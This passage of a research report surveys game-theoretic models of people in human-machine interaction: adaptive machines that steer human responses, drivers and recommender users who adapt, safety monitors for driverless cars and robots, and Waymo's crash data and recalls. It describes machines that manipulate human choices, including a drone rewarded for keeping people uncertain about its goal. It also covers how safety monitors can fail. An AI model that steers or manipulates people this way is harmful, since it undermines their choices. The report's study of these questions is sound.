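The best argument for modelling people as strategic is that they reason about the other players, and a machine that ignores this will mistake a demonstration for a preference, or a bluff for a fixed habit. A machine that models people's beliefs can also work out how to make its intentions clear without a designer scripting each signal. A machine without such a model can still mislead people by accident, but it cannot predict when it will. For example, a robot with a small tray might mislead people by bringing one plate at a time.

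This reasoning takes a lot of computation, however. To evaluate one offer in Ficici and Pfeffer's game, the model had to consider every set of chips the rival might hold, every offer the rival might make with each set, and the responder's likely reply. Each further level repeats all of this inside the level above, so the amount of computation grows exponentially. Assistance games have a similar problem. The original method searches over rules that specify an action for the person under every possible θ. With five actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 5^10 such rules, nearly ten million, at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant to her choice. Its method also no longer requires her to be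 perfectly rational. In the larger games it could then solve, the simulated person taught the robot, which interpreted her actions as teaching.

The robot also has to know which equilibrium to expect. Even the plate example has a second one between fully informed players, in which the person carries all four plates. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, had a robot work out the equilibrium during the task. Two arms had to pick up and deliver separate objects in a shared space, and either could go first. The robot gave each equilibrium, a, a probability of

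p(a) ∝ p_norm(a) × p_person(a)

The first term favours letting the arm that can finish sooner go first. The second starts uniform and shifts towards the equilibrium that the person's movements seem to fit.

With simulated people, this robot was about as fast as a selfish one that always expected the other arm to yield, and it needed far fewer safety stops to prevent collisions. In a pilot study with six real people, it caused more safety stops than either the selfish robot or a defensive one that usually waited. The sample was too small for significance tests, and the robot could move faster than the people, which may have affected the results. Bansal and colleagues noticed that stops became rarer over successive trials with the selfish and defensive robots, apparently because people learned what to expect and kept out of the way. With the robot that adapted to them, stops increased at first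 and then levelled off.

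## Whether people change their behaviour once they know the machine

The obstacle model cannot represent the kind of learning that Bansal and colleagues noticed. The leader-follower model represents a person as responding to the machine, but it predicts the same response at the thirtieth meeting as at the first. If people soon change how they respond, a machine that relies on either model will plan with outdated predictions.

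### Keeping a bar small

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied this with a very simple game, and Chasnov and colleagues published the work in the journal Scientific Reports in 2025. Each person moved a cursor left and right and tried to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height showed her cost, which depended on her position, h, and on a number, m, that a machine was choosing. She never saw m. The two costs were

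c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm

Her cost is zero when h is 0.1 and m is 0.7, while the machine's is zero when h and m are both zero. Their interests therefore differ but are not directly opposed.

The machine's best response is to set m equal to h, whatever the person does. The game can still settle at several different points, depending on how much each side accounts for the other's reactions. The costs below are calculated from the two formulas.

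| Outcome | What each side does | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Each makes its best response to the other's present action | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads | The person allows for how the machine will follow her | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | Each allows for the other's reactions and predicts them correctly | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | The machine picks a rule for reacting, and the person responds to the rule | 0.096 | 0 |

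Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 20 people recruited online who played for 10 to 14 minutes. In the first experiment, the machine adjusted m at one of seven speeds. At the slowest setting m stayed at −0.2, and people settled near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest setting m copied h at once, so a person who moved right took m with her. Her cost then became

0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096

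which is lowest when h is 0.2. People found that point, which is the outcome in which the person leads. By reacting instantly, the machine had put her in charge, although she could not see what she was leading.

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect with 30 people in each version of a similar game and found the same shift in the person's favour. When they also displayed the cost of nearby positions as a grid of shaded dots, the outcome moved back towards the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for the person. This is probably because the dots showed what each position would cost if the machine stayed where it was, which encouraged people to treat the machine as fixed.

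In Chasnov and colleagues' second experiment, the machine tried to learn how people react. It ran trials in pairs, shifted its rule for choosing m slightly between them, and measured how far the person moved. It then adopted the best rule for someone who reacts that way, and repeated the process ten times. People adapted to each new rule, and play moved towards consistent conjectures, where the person does better and the machine's cost is about double. This evidence is weaker than the first experiment's, because the two sides' rules changed by a statistically significant amount but their actions did not.

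The machine in the third experiment made no estimate of how people react. It followed the rule m = Lh, tried two values of L in consecutive trials, and adjusted L in whichever direction lowered its own cost. In theory, the best value for the machine is 5/11. With that rule, the linear terms in the person's cost cancel out. Each unit she moves to the right costs her 2/15 directly, but also raises m by 5/11, which saves her 22/75 × 5/11 = 2/15. Her cost becomes approximately

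0.397h² + 0.096

which is lowest when h is zero, exactly where the machine's cost is lowest too. Over ten rounds, people's actions moved towards that point. The machine's final costs were not significantly different from the minimum, although L had not quite settled at 5/11.

The people in this experiment were still responding optimally. Each looked for the position that made the bar smallest and more or less found it, but the machine's rule determined where that position was. Responding rationally therefore did not protect them, and responding less reliably would have made them harder to steer. The harm was modest in this game. The person's theoretical cost rose from 0.080 to 0.096, still well below the 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium.

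To resist, a person would have had to accept a taller bar whenever L moved in the wrong direction, so that the machine would learn to move L back. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that people could in principle reason at this level, and that the machine could then go a level higher, but they did not see this happen. Participants had little chance to try it, since each trial lasted 20 seconds and showed them only the bar. The experiments are good evidence that people adapt quickly to a machine's rule, even one they cannot see, but much weaker evidence of what people do once they understand the machine.

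### Learning to use the help

People who can watch a machine at work sometimes adapt to it deliberately. Many assistive robots share control with their users. The user pushes a joystick, the robot guesses her goal, usually with a noisily rational model, and the final movement is a blend:

movement = γ × (her command) + (1 − γ) × (the robot's command)

The guess relies on her pushing the joystick as she would without help. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested that assumption with 24 people, who used arrow keys to steer a fast, spiked ball into bubbles. Everyone played for a minute at each of three settings: γ = 1, with no assistance; γ = 0.5; and γ = 0, where the keys affected only the machine's guess about which bubble the player wanted.

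More assistance led to higher scores, and people described playing differently at each setting. Without help, 16 used a specific trick, such as moving along diagonals. With the equal blend, 11 aimed for clusters of bubbles, and several left the fine movements to the machine. One said they "stopped caring about accuracy". When the machine had full control of the ball, 10 pressed keys more or less at random and 8 barely pressed any. The recorded key presses fit these accounts, with the most changes of direction without help and the fewest when the machine was in control.

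Random key presses are a problem for a machine that treats each one as evidence of what the player wants. They hardly mattered in this game, because any bubble was worth popping, but they would matter more for someone using a robot arm to reach for a particular medicine bottle.

In Aronson and Short's second study, the assistance worked against the user. Thirty people, mostly students passing through a public space, tried to pick up one of two cups of sweets with a robot arm. Half of the arm's movement came from an assistance system that pulled it towards three points around the cups, none of them above a cup. People succeeded in 42 of their first 120 attempts. Those who had done badly then got an easier setting, and those who had done well got a harder one. Everyone picked up a cup at least once.

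Some people explained how they had dealt with the pull. One began by moving the joystick around to see how the arm responded. A machine that infers a goal from every movement would misread this. Others looked for places where the arm would stay roughly still and started lowering it from there. Nobody had designed these resting places, which resulted from how the pull and the arm interacted.

Aronson and Short argue that people could not have succeeded without compensating for the contrary assistance. That seems right, but compensating does not require any knowledge of the machine, since someone who sees the arm drifting left can just push right. Improvement with practice is better evidence of learning, but it was small. People averaged 0.3 more successes in the second half of their eight attempts at matched difficulty (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.56). Every attempt included the contrary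 pull, so some of that gain could have come from getting used to the joystick.

### Twelve meetings with a pushy car

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) more directly tested the leader-follower model's assumption that people respond in a fixed way. A simulated car treated every meeting with a person as a new leader-follower game. The car earned rewards for slowing the person down without a collision, while the person earned points for making progress, staying on the road and not crashing. Each person met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout.

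Forty-five people online watched the start of each meeting and then chose whether to yield or try to pass. They tried to pass significantly more often at the last meeting than at the first, except at the roundabout, because few people had yielded there to begin with. Another ten people drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals. In all three settings, they got significantly farther along the road at the last meeting than at the first. They had practised without the other car until they reached expert scores, so general improvement at the simulator is unlikely to explain the result.

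The car lost its influence because it kept making the same kind of move, as if people would always respond the same way. People had a strong reason to resist this car, since its purpose was to hold them up. They might have gone on yielding to one that merged only when its lane was ending. Still, a dozen meetings is not many. *Strategic adaptation of humans playing computer algorithms in a repeated constant-sum game* describes similar behaviour in a more abstract contest, where one side's gain was the other's loss. People played 100 rounds against each of three algorithms that looked for patterns in their choices. The paper reports that they adjusted to each algorithm, changing how often they chose each action and how recent rounds influenced their choices.

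### Machines that expect people to learn

Sagheb and colleagues' remedy was to put the learning into the human model. In this report's notation for states and actions, their model has three parts:

u_H^t = π_H(x^t, z^t)

z^(t+1) = g_s(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t, z^t, φ^t)

φ^(t+1) = g_l(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t, φ^t)

Here z is the person's present strategy, such as yielding to cars that merge, and φ describes how she changes it in response to what happens. The functions g_s and g_l update z and φ. The machine can't observe either, so it assigns probabilities to their possible values and revises these probabilities as it watches her. It then chooses actions for their effect on both the present meeting and later ones.

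How a driver adapts to a car affects how the car should plan. In one simulation, the driver starts out yielding but becomes assertive if the car has merged ahead in more than three of their last six meetings, and goes back to yielding after a crash. A leader-follower car merges whenever merging looks best at the time, which soon makes the driver assertive. A car that has learned the driver's rule has a reason to limit its merges. Over 100 simulated meetings, the car with the fuller model of the driver had fewer collisions and slowed the driver more.

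Calculating the best plan for this model takes too much computation for many real tasks, so Sagheb and colleagues built a simpler version for a drone. Eleven people, ten of them men, carried blocks back and forth across a room to build a tower while the drone flew across their path. Each person made 25 crossings with each of two controllers. The leader-follower drone always gave way once the person came within a fixed distance. The other drone maximised

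R_R = Σ r_R + λ × entropy(b_H)

where b_H is the person's belief, one step ahead, about what the drone is trying to achieve. Sadigh and colleagues had rewarded a car for becoming less uncertain about the driver. This formula rewards the drone for making the person more uncertain about the drone, which some definitions would count as manipulation. In practice, it switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when someone was very close.

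The leader-follower drone spent significantly more time backing away from people. It also seemed to reverse for longer as people got to know it, but the difference between the first eight crossings and the last eight was not significant (p = 0.09). The study therefore shows that people gave way to the unpredictable drone more often, but it provides only weak evidence that familiarity was the reason. People may also have waited because a drone that sometimes comes very close is alarming.

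The driving study separated these explanations better. Twenty drivers, averaging about 24 years old, each met a simulated car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection under each of three controllers. One controller used the leader-follower model, another added random noise to the leader-follower car's actions, and the third used the full model of how people adapt. All three influenced drivers at the start. By the end, drivers had learned to counter the leader-follower car and the noisy one, but the third car could still slow them on the highway and cross ahead of them at the intersection. The third car had the fewest collisions at the intersection and about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

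Drivers rated this car the hardest to predict and said they changed their own driving more because of it. The noisy car failed, which suggests that unpredictability alone was not enough. Small random errors in steering and speed don't hide a car's goal if it always tries to cut in. The adaptive car could change its goal when drivers worked it out.

These results support the claim that people adapt, but they cast doubt on the idea that adaptation will limit a machine's influence. A machine can plan for this adaptation, as the one in Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment did without an explicit model of the person. However, thirty meetings may not have been enough for drivers to work out the adaptive car, and Sagheb and colleagues did not test whether its influence would have faded later.

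### Training the recommender

Users of recommender systems have had years to learn how these systems behave. Most of the systems learn from clicks, and most are built on the assumption that a click reflects what the user thinks of the item. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the naive user this assumes with a strategic one. A naive user picks the response to the current item that she will enjoy most now, while a strategic user also counts the enjoyment she expects from later items, which depend on her response.

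Suppose a user would get 1 unit of enjoyment from watching a cat video, but she believes doing so will fill her next ten recommendations with cat videos worth 0.3 each. If she skips it, she expects ten more varied videos worth 0.5 each. Watching totals 4 and skipping totals 5, so a strategic user skips a video she would have liked, and the system infers that she dislikes cat videos.

Cen and colleagues tested for this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Half read that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half read that the study was about the general population's tastes. After a warm-up session, some people read that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, some read that it would pay more attention to how long they listened, and the rest got no new information. The songs were random throughout,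 so any differences between the groups had to come from what people believed.

People who had read about likes rated an average of 11.7 songs in the five-minute session that followed, compared with 6.4 for those who had read about listening time. The listening-time group also rated about three fewer songs than people given no information, even though its instructions did not mention ratings. That makes it harder to argue that people were only doing what they thought the researchers wanted. People who were promised recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than people who were not, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm.

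The theory predicted that people with recommendations at stake would respond more strongly to information about how the algorithm worked, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that they did. The researchers suggest that people already believed, from using real platforms, that likes matter most. Alternatively, some people may have acted on the information without considering what they would gain from it.

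When Cen and colleagues asked people about real platforms, around 47% described clear attempts to shape their recommendations. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts so that a friend's video would not affect their own feed. The 47% figure is rough because the question gave examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted people to agree, and because ChatGPT sorted the answers, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

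Other surveys found similar behaviour. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 users. Most had acted to shape their own recommendations, and 32 had also interacted with content, or avoided it, to change what other people would see. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes TikTok users who follow accounts and share posts partly to resist the suppression of marginalised groups, and social media users who write in coded language to avoid mistaken moderation.

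To a platform, strategic clicks look just like sincere ones. Cen and colleagues give the example of a new algorithm that gets more likes. The company might conclude that users prefer it, when they are clicking more to correct its worse suggestions. Collecting more clicks would not resolve this, because each click still depends on what the user thinks the algorithm will do with it.

### Stepping out in front of a careful car

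A driverless car that always stops for people gives them a reason to walk in front of it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both want to avoid a collision. Pedestrians usually wait for a human driver because the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. Millard-Ball explains in UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* that pedestrians know a self-driving car won't be drunk or distracted and will obey the law.

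Suppose, for illustration, that crossing now instead of waiting is worth 5 points to the pedestrian and being hit is worth −10,000. If one driver in 1,000 would fail to stop, stepping out is worth 5 − 10 = −5 points on average, so she waits. If only one car in 10,000 would fail to stop, stepping out is worth 5 − 1 = 4 points, so she crosses. Her preferences are the same in both cases, but the safer car is slowed down because she now steps out in front of it.

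Planners could respond in opposite ways. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a post adapted from Millard-Ball's paper, suggests that they might remove crossings, put up fences and crack down on jaywalking to keep traffic moving. Or they could let pedestrians have the streets and move drop-off points to the edge of busy districts.

Millard-Ball's argument is a model of what people would do, and he had not tried stepping in front of a driverless car when UC Santa Cruz wrote about the work. The argument depends on pedestrians knowing how these cars behave and trusting them to behave that way every time. It leaves open how quickly pedestrians would learn this. Scientific American expects them to learn quickly, but a pedestrian who tests the theory and is wrong may be killed.

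The road incidents described above are consistent with the model but do not test it, because they provide no comparison between people who knew the cars' habits and people who did not. The drivers who kept Google's car waiting at a four-way stop may have done the same to any hesitant driver. Waymo's move to more assertive driving would make sense if other drivers were taking advantage of its cars, but passive cars could also cause delays when everyone around them was being polite.

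Some laboratory evidence suggests that people treat an unconditionally generous machine less generously than they treat other people. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment in which people played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before deciding whether to cooperate. When they knew that their partner was a machine that almost always cooperated, they cooperated less than people did with one another. They cooperated about as much with machines designed to act fairly as they did with people. But they also cooperated less with selfish machines, so a lower rate of cooperation does not by itself show that people were exploiting generosity.

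If pedestrians do learn to exploit careful cars, driving more assertively will help only in some situations. Edging forward may settle who goes first at a four-way stop, but a car can do little about a pedestrian who is already in the road and knows that it will brake.

### What larger studies would need to show

The evidence that people adapt is fairly strong, because it comes from quite different tasks and from both recorded behaviour and people's own accounts. How fast they adapt outside a laboratory is much less certain. Most of the experiments with robots and simulated cars had between 10 and 30 participants, many of them students, and 21 of the 24 people in the bubble study were under 25. Several of the main tests in Sagheb and colleagues' later studies also counted repeated meetings with the same person as separate evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are.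 Cen and colleagues had a larger and older sample, and people over 35 also adapted, though they used the buttons more while younger people skipped more songs. But a bad song recommendation does almost no harm, so people could experiment freely.

The simple tasks probably made learning faster than it would be on a road. Participants met the same machine many times in one sitting, saw their score, and lost only points when they crashed. A real driver might meet a driverless car once a week, in different weather and traffic each time, and have good reason not to test its limits. But a whole fleet can run the same software, so the driver can apply what they learn from one car to thousands of others, and can also get tips from other people. A software update could then suddenly make all of that knowledge wrong.

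A more convincing study would follow the same drivers for months and compare how they treat driverless cars and human drivers. Without that comparison, a general rise in aggressive driving could look like adaptation to the machines. The study would also change the cars' behaviour partway through. Drivers who had learned the old behaviour should at first misjudge the cars more often than drivers new to the cars do.

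Even that would not show whether drivers are strategic in the full sense, because someone can learn a car's habits and still think only about the present encounter. Researchers could test this using Cen and colleagues' method of varying the future consequences while keeping the present situation the same. Some drivers would learn that the car remembers how each person treats it, and others that it forgets after every encounter. If the first group refused to yield even when yielding was quicker, they would be giving up time now to change what the car did later.

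## Whether counting on people's responses makes machines safer

A car that has started merging because it predicted that another driver would brake is in danger if she is looking at her phone, or if she refuses to yield so that the car will behave differently next time. This is the main safety argument for modelling people as moving obstacles, since a car that does so never needs anyone to notice it. The reply is that such a car can freeze, or hesitate where the drivers behind it do not expect it to.

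In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) point out that the actions that most influence people often leave a robot no safe way to back out. Grabbing quickly for a mug is a good way to make somebody choose another, but it leaves the robot little time to stop if she keeps reaching for the same one.

How much a car should count on a driver to respond therefore depends on what happens if she does not, which is why the thresholds in the earlier merge examples were so different, at about 98% and one third. A car can accept a lower threshold if it can still abandon the merge after seeing that she has not slowed down. Several research groups have tried to build machines that influence people but always keep a fallback in case those people do not respond.

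### Situations with no way out

A safety monitor is a program that watches over a planner. It lets the planner drive as it likes until a collision is about to become unavoidable, then takes control. To find that point, engineers usually treat the encounter as a game in which the person is trying to cause a crash. In steps of time, the calculation is

D(x) = min{ d(x), max over u_R of min over u_H of D(x′) }

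Here d(x) is the distance between the two vehicles now, and x′ is the next state. D(x) is the closest they will come if the car does its best to stay away and the driver does her best to hit it. If D(x) is zero or less, the car cannot guarantee that it will avoid a collision. Unlike the disc of places a pedestrian could reach, this calculation allows for the car reacting to what the driver does.

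Hardly anyone drives like that, so the monitor intervenes too often. Suppose a car moves into the lane ahead of a driver who is going 5 metres per second faster. The car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, and she accelerates at a_H. Before their speeds match, the gap between them shrinks by

5² / (2 × (3 − a_H)) metres

| The worst the driver might do | Gap the car needs |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 12.5 m |
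| Keep her speed | 4.2 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 2.5 m |

A monitor that guards against all three needs a gap of 12.5 metres. If it could safely rule out acceleration, 4.2 metres would do.

### Ruling out unlikely actions

In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) keep the worst-case calculation but limit the actions it covers. The car checks whether the human driver is behaving as the leader-follower model predicts and, if she is, guards against fewer of her possible actions.

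It begins by considering two roles for her. A follower responds to the car's plan:

P(u_H | x, u_R; follow, β) ∝ exp(β R_H(x, u_H, u_R))

A leader chooses her path on the assumption that the car will make way, where u_R* is the car's best response to her:

P(u_H | x; lead, β) ∝ exp(β R_H(x, u_H, u_R*(x, u_H)))

The car then uses her last two seconds of driving to infer her role, λ, and her rationality parameter together:

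new b(λ, β) ∝ P(observed u_H | x, u_R; λ, β) × b(λ, β)

Each of the two roles can have a β of 0.1, 1 or 20, which gives six combinations. As with the quadcopter, β measures confidence in the model, so the probability shifts to the lowest β if neither role explains her driving.

Next, the car averages its predictions over the six combinations and discards any path with a probability below 0.001. It finds the strongest braking, the strongest acceleration and the sharpest steering in each direction among the remaining paths, and uses these as the limits on u_H when it calculates D. This calculation is slow, so the researchers ran it in advance for many different limits, and the car looks up the matching result.

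A simplified version with invented numbers shows what the inference does to the merge. Suppose the car considers three kinds of driver:

| | Brakes | Keeps her speed | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follower** | 95% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| **Leader** | 1% | 59% | 40% |
| **Neither** | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The three start out equally likely, and the car ignores any action with a probability below 1%. At first the chance that she accelerates is 25%, so the car needs 12.5 metres. After she brakes at four steps in a row, that chance is just under 1%, so the car needs only 4.2 metres. If she then accelerates, the probability that she is neither a follower nor a leader jumps from 1.5% to 50%, and the car needs 12.5 metres again, but it may already have moved into a six-metre gap.

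### Removing one part at a time

Tian and colleagues tested their monitor in simulated roundabout merges and highway lane changes. The planner always assumed that the driver would follow, which was sometimes wrong, so the monitor had errors to catch. Each figure below comes from 20 interactions and measures how often the monitor took control:

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst-case monitor | Roundabout, new monitor | Highway, worst-case monitor | Highway, new monitor |
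|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational follower | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Noisy follower | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores the car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

There were no collisions with either monitor. When the driver ignored the car, the new monitor was almost as cautious as the worst-case one.

The researchers then removed one part of their method at a time. Without the measure of confidence, the car relied entirely on the game model and collided in 25% of roundabout merges with the driver who ignored it. When they kept the measure of confidence but used a model in which drivers do not respond to the car, there were no collisions. But the car intervened about as often with a cooperative driver as the worst-case monitor did (24.7 against 23.3), because it wrongly counted her making room as a failure of its predictions.

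This is the most direct evidence on the disagreement so far. The response model reduced needless interventions, and allowing for the model being wrong prevented crashes. However, a monitor that let one merge in ten end in a crash would have about a 12% chance of getting through 20 merges without a crash. The inattentive driver was also an easy case, because she ignored the car from the start, so nothing in her behaviour suggested she would respond to it. A real driver might brake for the car and then look down at her phone.

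Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers and found that their monitor classified fewer of them as unsafe than the worst-case monitor did. But people drove in ways that even the most permissive version of the method would have prevented. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the monitor is still too cautious, though some of the drivers may have been taking real risks.

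### Getting the mug without a collision

A robot can avoid every collision by staying still, so a monitor that only prevents collisions does not solve the freezing problem. In a reach-avoid game, the robot tries to reach a goal and avoid failure on the way, while an imagined opponent tries to prevent both.

Pandya and colleagues trained a robot against a simulated opponent whose possible movements were limited by the robot's own plan. In their simulation, a robot arm and a person's arm each reach for one of four objects, two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person wants a different kind of object from the robot, and switches if she thinks they are both going for the same kind. A neural network learned to predict her next second of movement from the robot's next two seconds of planned movement. The robot then trained against an opponent that could make any movement the network rated as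 plausible given that plan. If the robot's reach for a bottle would probably send her towards a mug, the robot has less to guard against near the bottle.

They ran 1,000 trials with each kind of robot:

| Robot | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Guards against every possible action | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predictions ignore its plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
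| Predictions depend on its plan | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

The last two robots have the same structure, but only one accounts for its own plan in its predictions. Including the plan made the robot 24% faster. Collisions rose from 15 to 19 in 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The last robot also met two people it had not trained for. With a person who never changed her goal, it collided in 1.8% of trials. It would try to make her switch, then give up and choose another object. With a person who always went for whatever she thought the robot wanted, collisions rose to 3.8%. The researchers tested no other robot with these two people, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from counting on the person's response.

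The method's safety depends on the person's real behaviour falling within the range the network predicts. It stayed safe with the stubborn person because the robot guards against a spread of likely actions, which usually included her carrying on as before. The simulation also gave the robot a stronger arm than the person's, which probably helped it get out of her way.

### Allowing for what the robot will learn

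In the merge example, the car could end up in a six-metre gap because its monitor assumed that the limits on the driver's actions would stay the same. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, correct this by including the robot's beliefs in the state. Leaving out the goal, their calculation becomes

D(x, b) = min{ d(x), max over u_R of min over u_H in U(b) of D(x′, b′) }

U(b) is the set of actions that the robot considers plausible when its belief is b, and b′ is its belief after seeing what the person does. In the merge, a driver who has braked four times might keep her speed for one step. The chance that she accelerates next would then rise to nearly 4%, which puts acceleration back in the set. A car using this method would leave enough room for her to keep her speed and then accelerate. It would still not be ready for her to accelerate straight after braking.

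Hu and colleagues' guarantee depends on what they call the inference hypothesis, which is that before a person does something, the robot has already given at least a minimum probability to some type of person who would do it. If this always holds, and the robot starts in a state the calculation classifies as safe, it will reach its goal without a collision.

They tested this with a simulated car approaching someone crossing the road, who could be a pedestrian or a much faster Segway rider. The car ignored a type once its probability fell below 20%. In a second set of trials, people broke the hypothesis by acting like types with a probability as low as 5%. Each figure comes from 1,000 trials:

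| Car's approach | Failures, hypothesis true | Failures, hypothesis broken | Average time, hypothesis true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the likeliest type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |
| Ignores unlikely types | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.2 s |
| Always guards against both types | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |
| Allows for what it will learn | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7 s |

Allowing for learning saved about a second and a half compared with guarding against both types, but the car was no longer safe when the assumption about people was wrong.

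An exact solution is practical only for small problems like this one. For larger ones, Hu and colleagues trained the car by trial and error, and they acknowledge that this version has no theoretical guarantee. With a person who walked somewhat erratically towards a goal, it failed in 0.5% of trials. A second car, trained to guard against everything, failed in 5.2% and often ran out of time. But with an opponent trained to cause collisions and not bound by the inference hypothesis, the first car failed in 36.4% of trials and the more cautious one in 8.1%. Few pedestrians behave like that opponent, so the last two figures are weak evidence of how either car would handle ordinary inattention.

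In one trial, the simulated person hid whether she was a pedestrian or a Segway rider by alternating between movements typical of each. The car deliberately turned left, which prompted her to make a movement that revealed she was a pedestrian, and then passed safely in front of her. Influencing her made the car safer because it learned what she could do before it committed to passing.

All of these methods, even the worst-case monitor, assume limits on how fast a driver can accelerate or turn. The others also assume that her recent behaviour is a guide to what she might do next. That assumption is least reliable just after she stops paying attention.

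Tests of safety monitors with real people are less common, and they do not always involve predicting what someone will do. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), 83 people drove in a racing simulator with a monitor that adjusted their steering, braking and acceleration. They drove more safely with the monitor than without it, though it used no explicit model of their intentions. But the monitor corrected the driver of its own car, who did not have to notice another vehicle and give way.

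### Driverless cars on public roads

Waymo's cars have become more assertive since about the middle of 2025. In June, SFist (2025) reported that they had begun rolling forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. In December, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) described one that set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company needed more assertive driving to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic.

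Waymo compares its crash record with that of human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, whoever was at fault. The reduction varied with the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
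| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |

Front-to-rear crashes made up about half of Waymo's total. A car can do more to avoid hitting others than to stop others from hitting it, which may explain why this reduction was the smallest of the three. Some of these crashes may also have happened because the car braked when the driver behind did not expect it, but the counts do not show how many.

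The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, and that Waymo's rate was higher than the human one in Austin. All of those miles came before the reports of assertive driving.

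Waymo's own figures, which cover both periods, show an 82% reduction in injury crashes at about 170 million miles and again at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). If the cars had become much more dangerous over those last 50 million miles, the overall reduction should have shrunk. This is some evidence that assertive driving has not caused a large rise in injuries, but the software, the vehicles and the mix of cities were changing too. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, makes a similar point about the changing technology in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

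Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers does not isolate the effect of modelling how people respond. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so even a driverless car that modelled everyone as a moving obstacle might crash much less often than people do. The comparison also leaves out some of the harms of excessive caution, such as blocked traffic or a crash between two other cars trying to get past the driverless one.

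The human crash rates in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways, where its cars have had the most trouble with regulators. The company paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026 after cars entered construction zones, and brought them back gradually from late July. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall in which cars had driven past signs closing the ramps.

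Sataua reports that three more cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. In San Francisco, another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company again paused freeway rides nationwide. It says there were no collisions or injuries. Later that month it issued two recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, and one was for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

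Most of these failures do not seem to come from wrongly expecting someone to yield. Driving past a closure sign, for example, is a mistake about the road. The incidents with police are more relevant, because an officer who holds up a hand or slows a line of traffic is telling drivers what to do. A car could predict exactly where the patrol vehicles were going and still not understand that it should stay behind them. But it is not clear from the public accounts whether Waymo's model of human behavior was at fault.

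### An experiment that would separate the two models

To test whether counting on people's responses is safer, researchers would need to run the same planner with and without a response model, on the road or in a good simulator. The car's goals, candidate manoeuvres and safety monitor would stay the same, and only the predictions would change, from P(u_H | x) to P(u_H | x, u_R). The INTERACT researchers made this kind of swap in 2026, but with simulated traffic.

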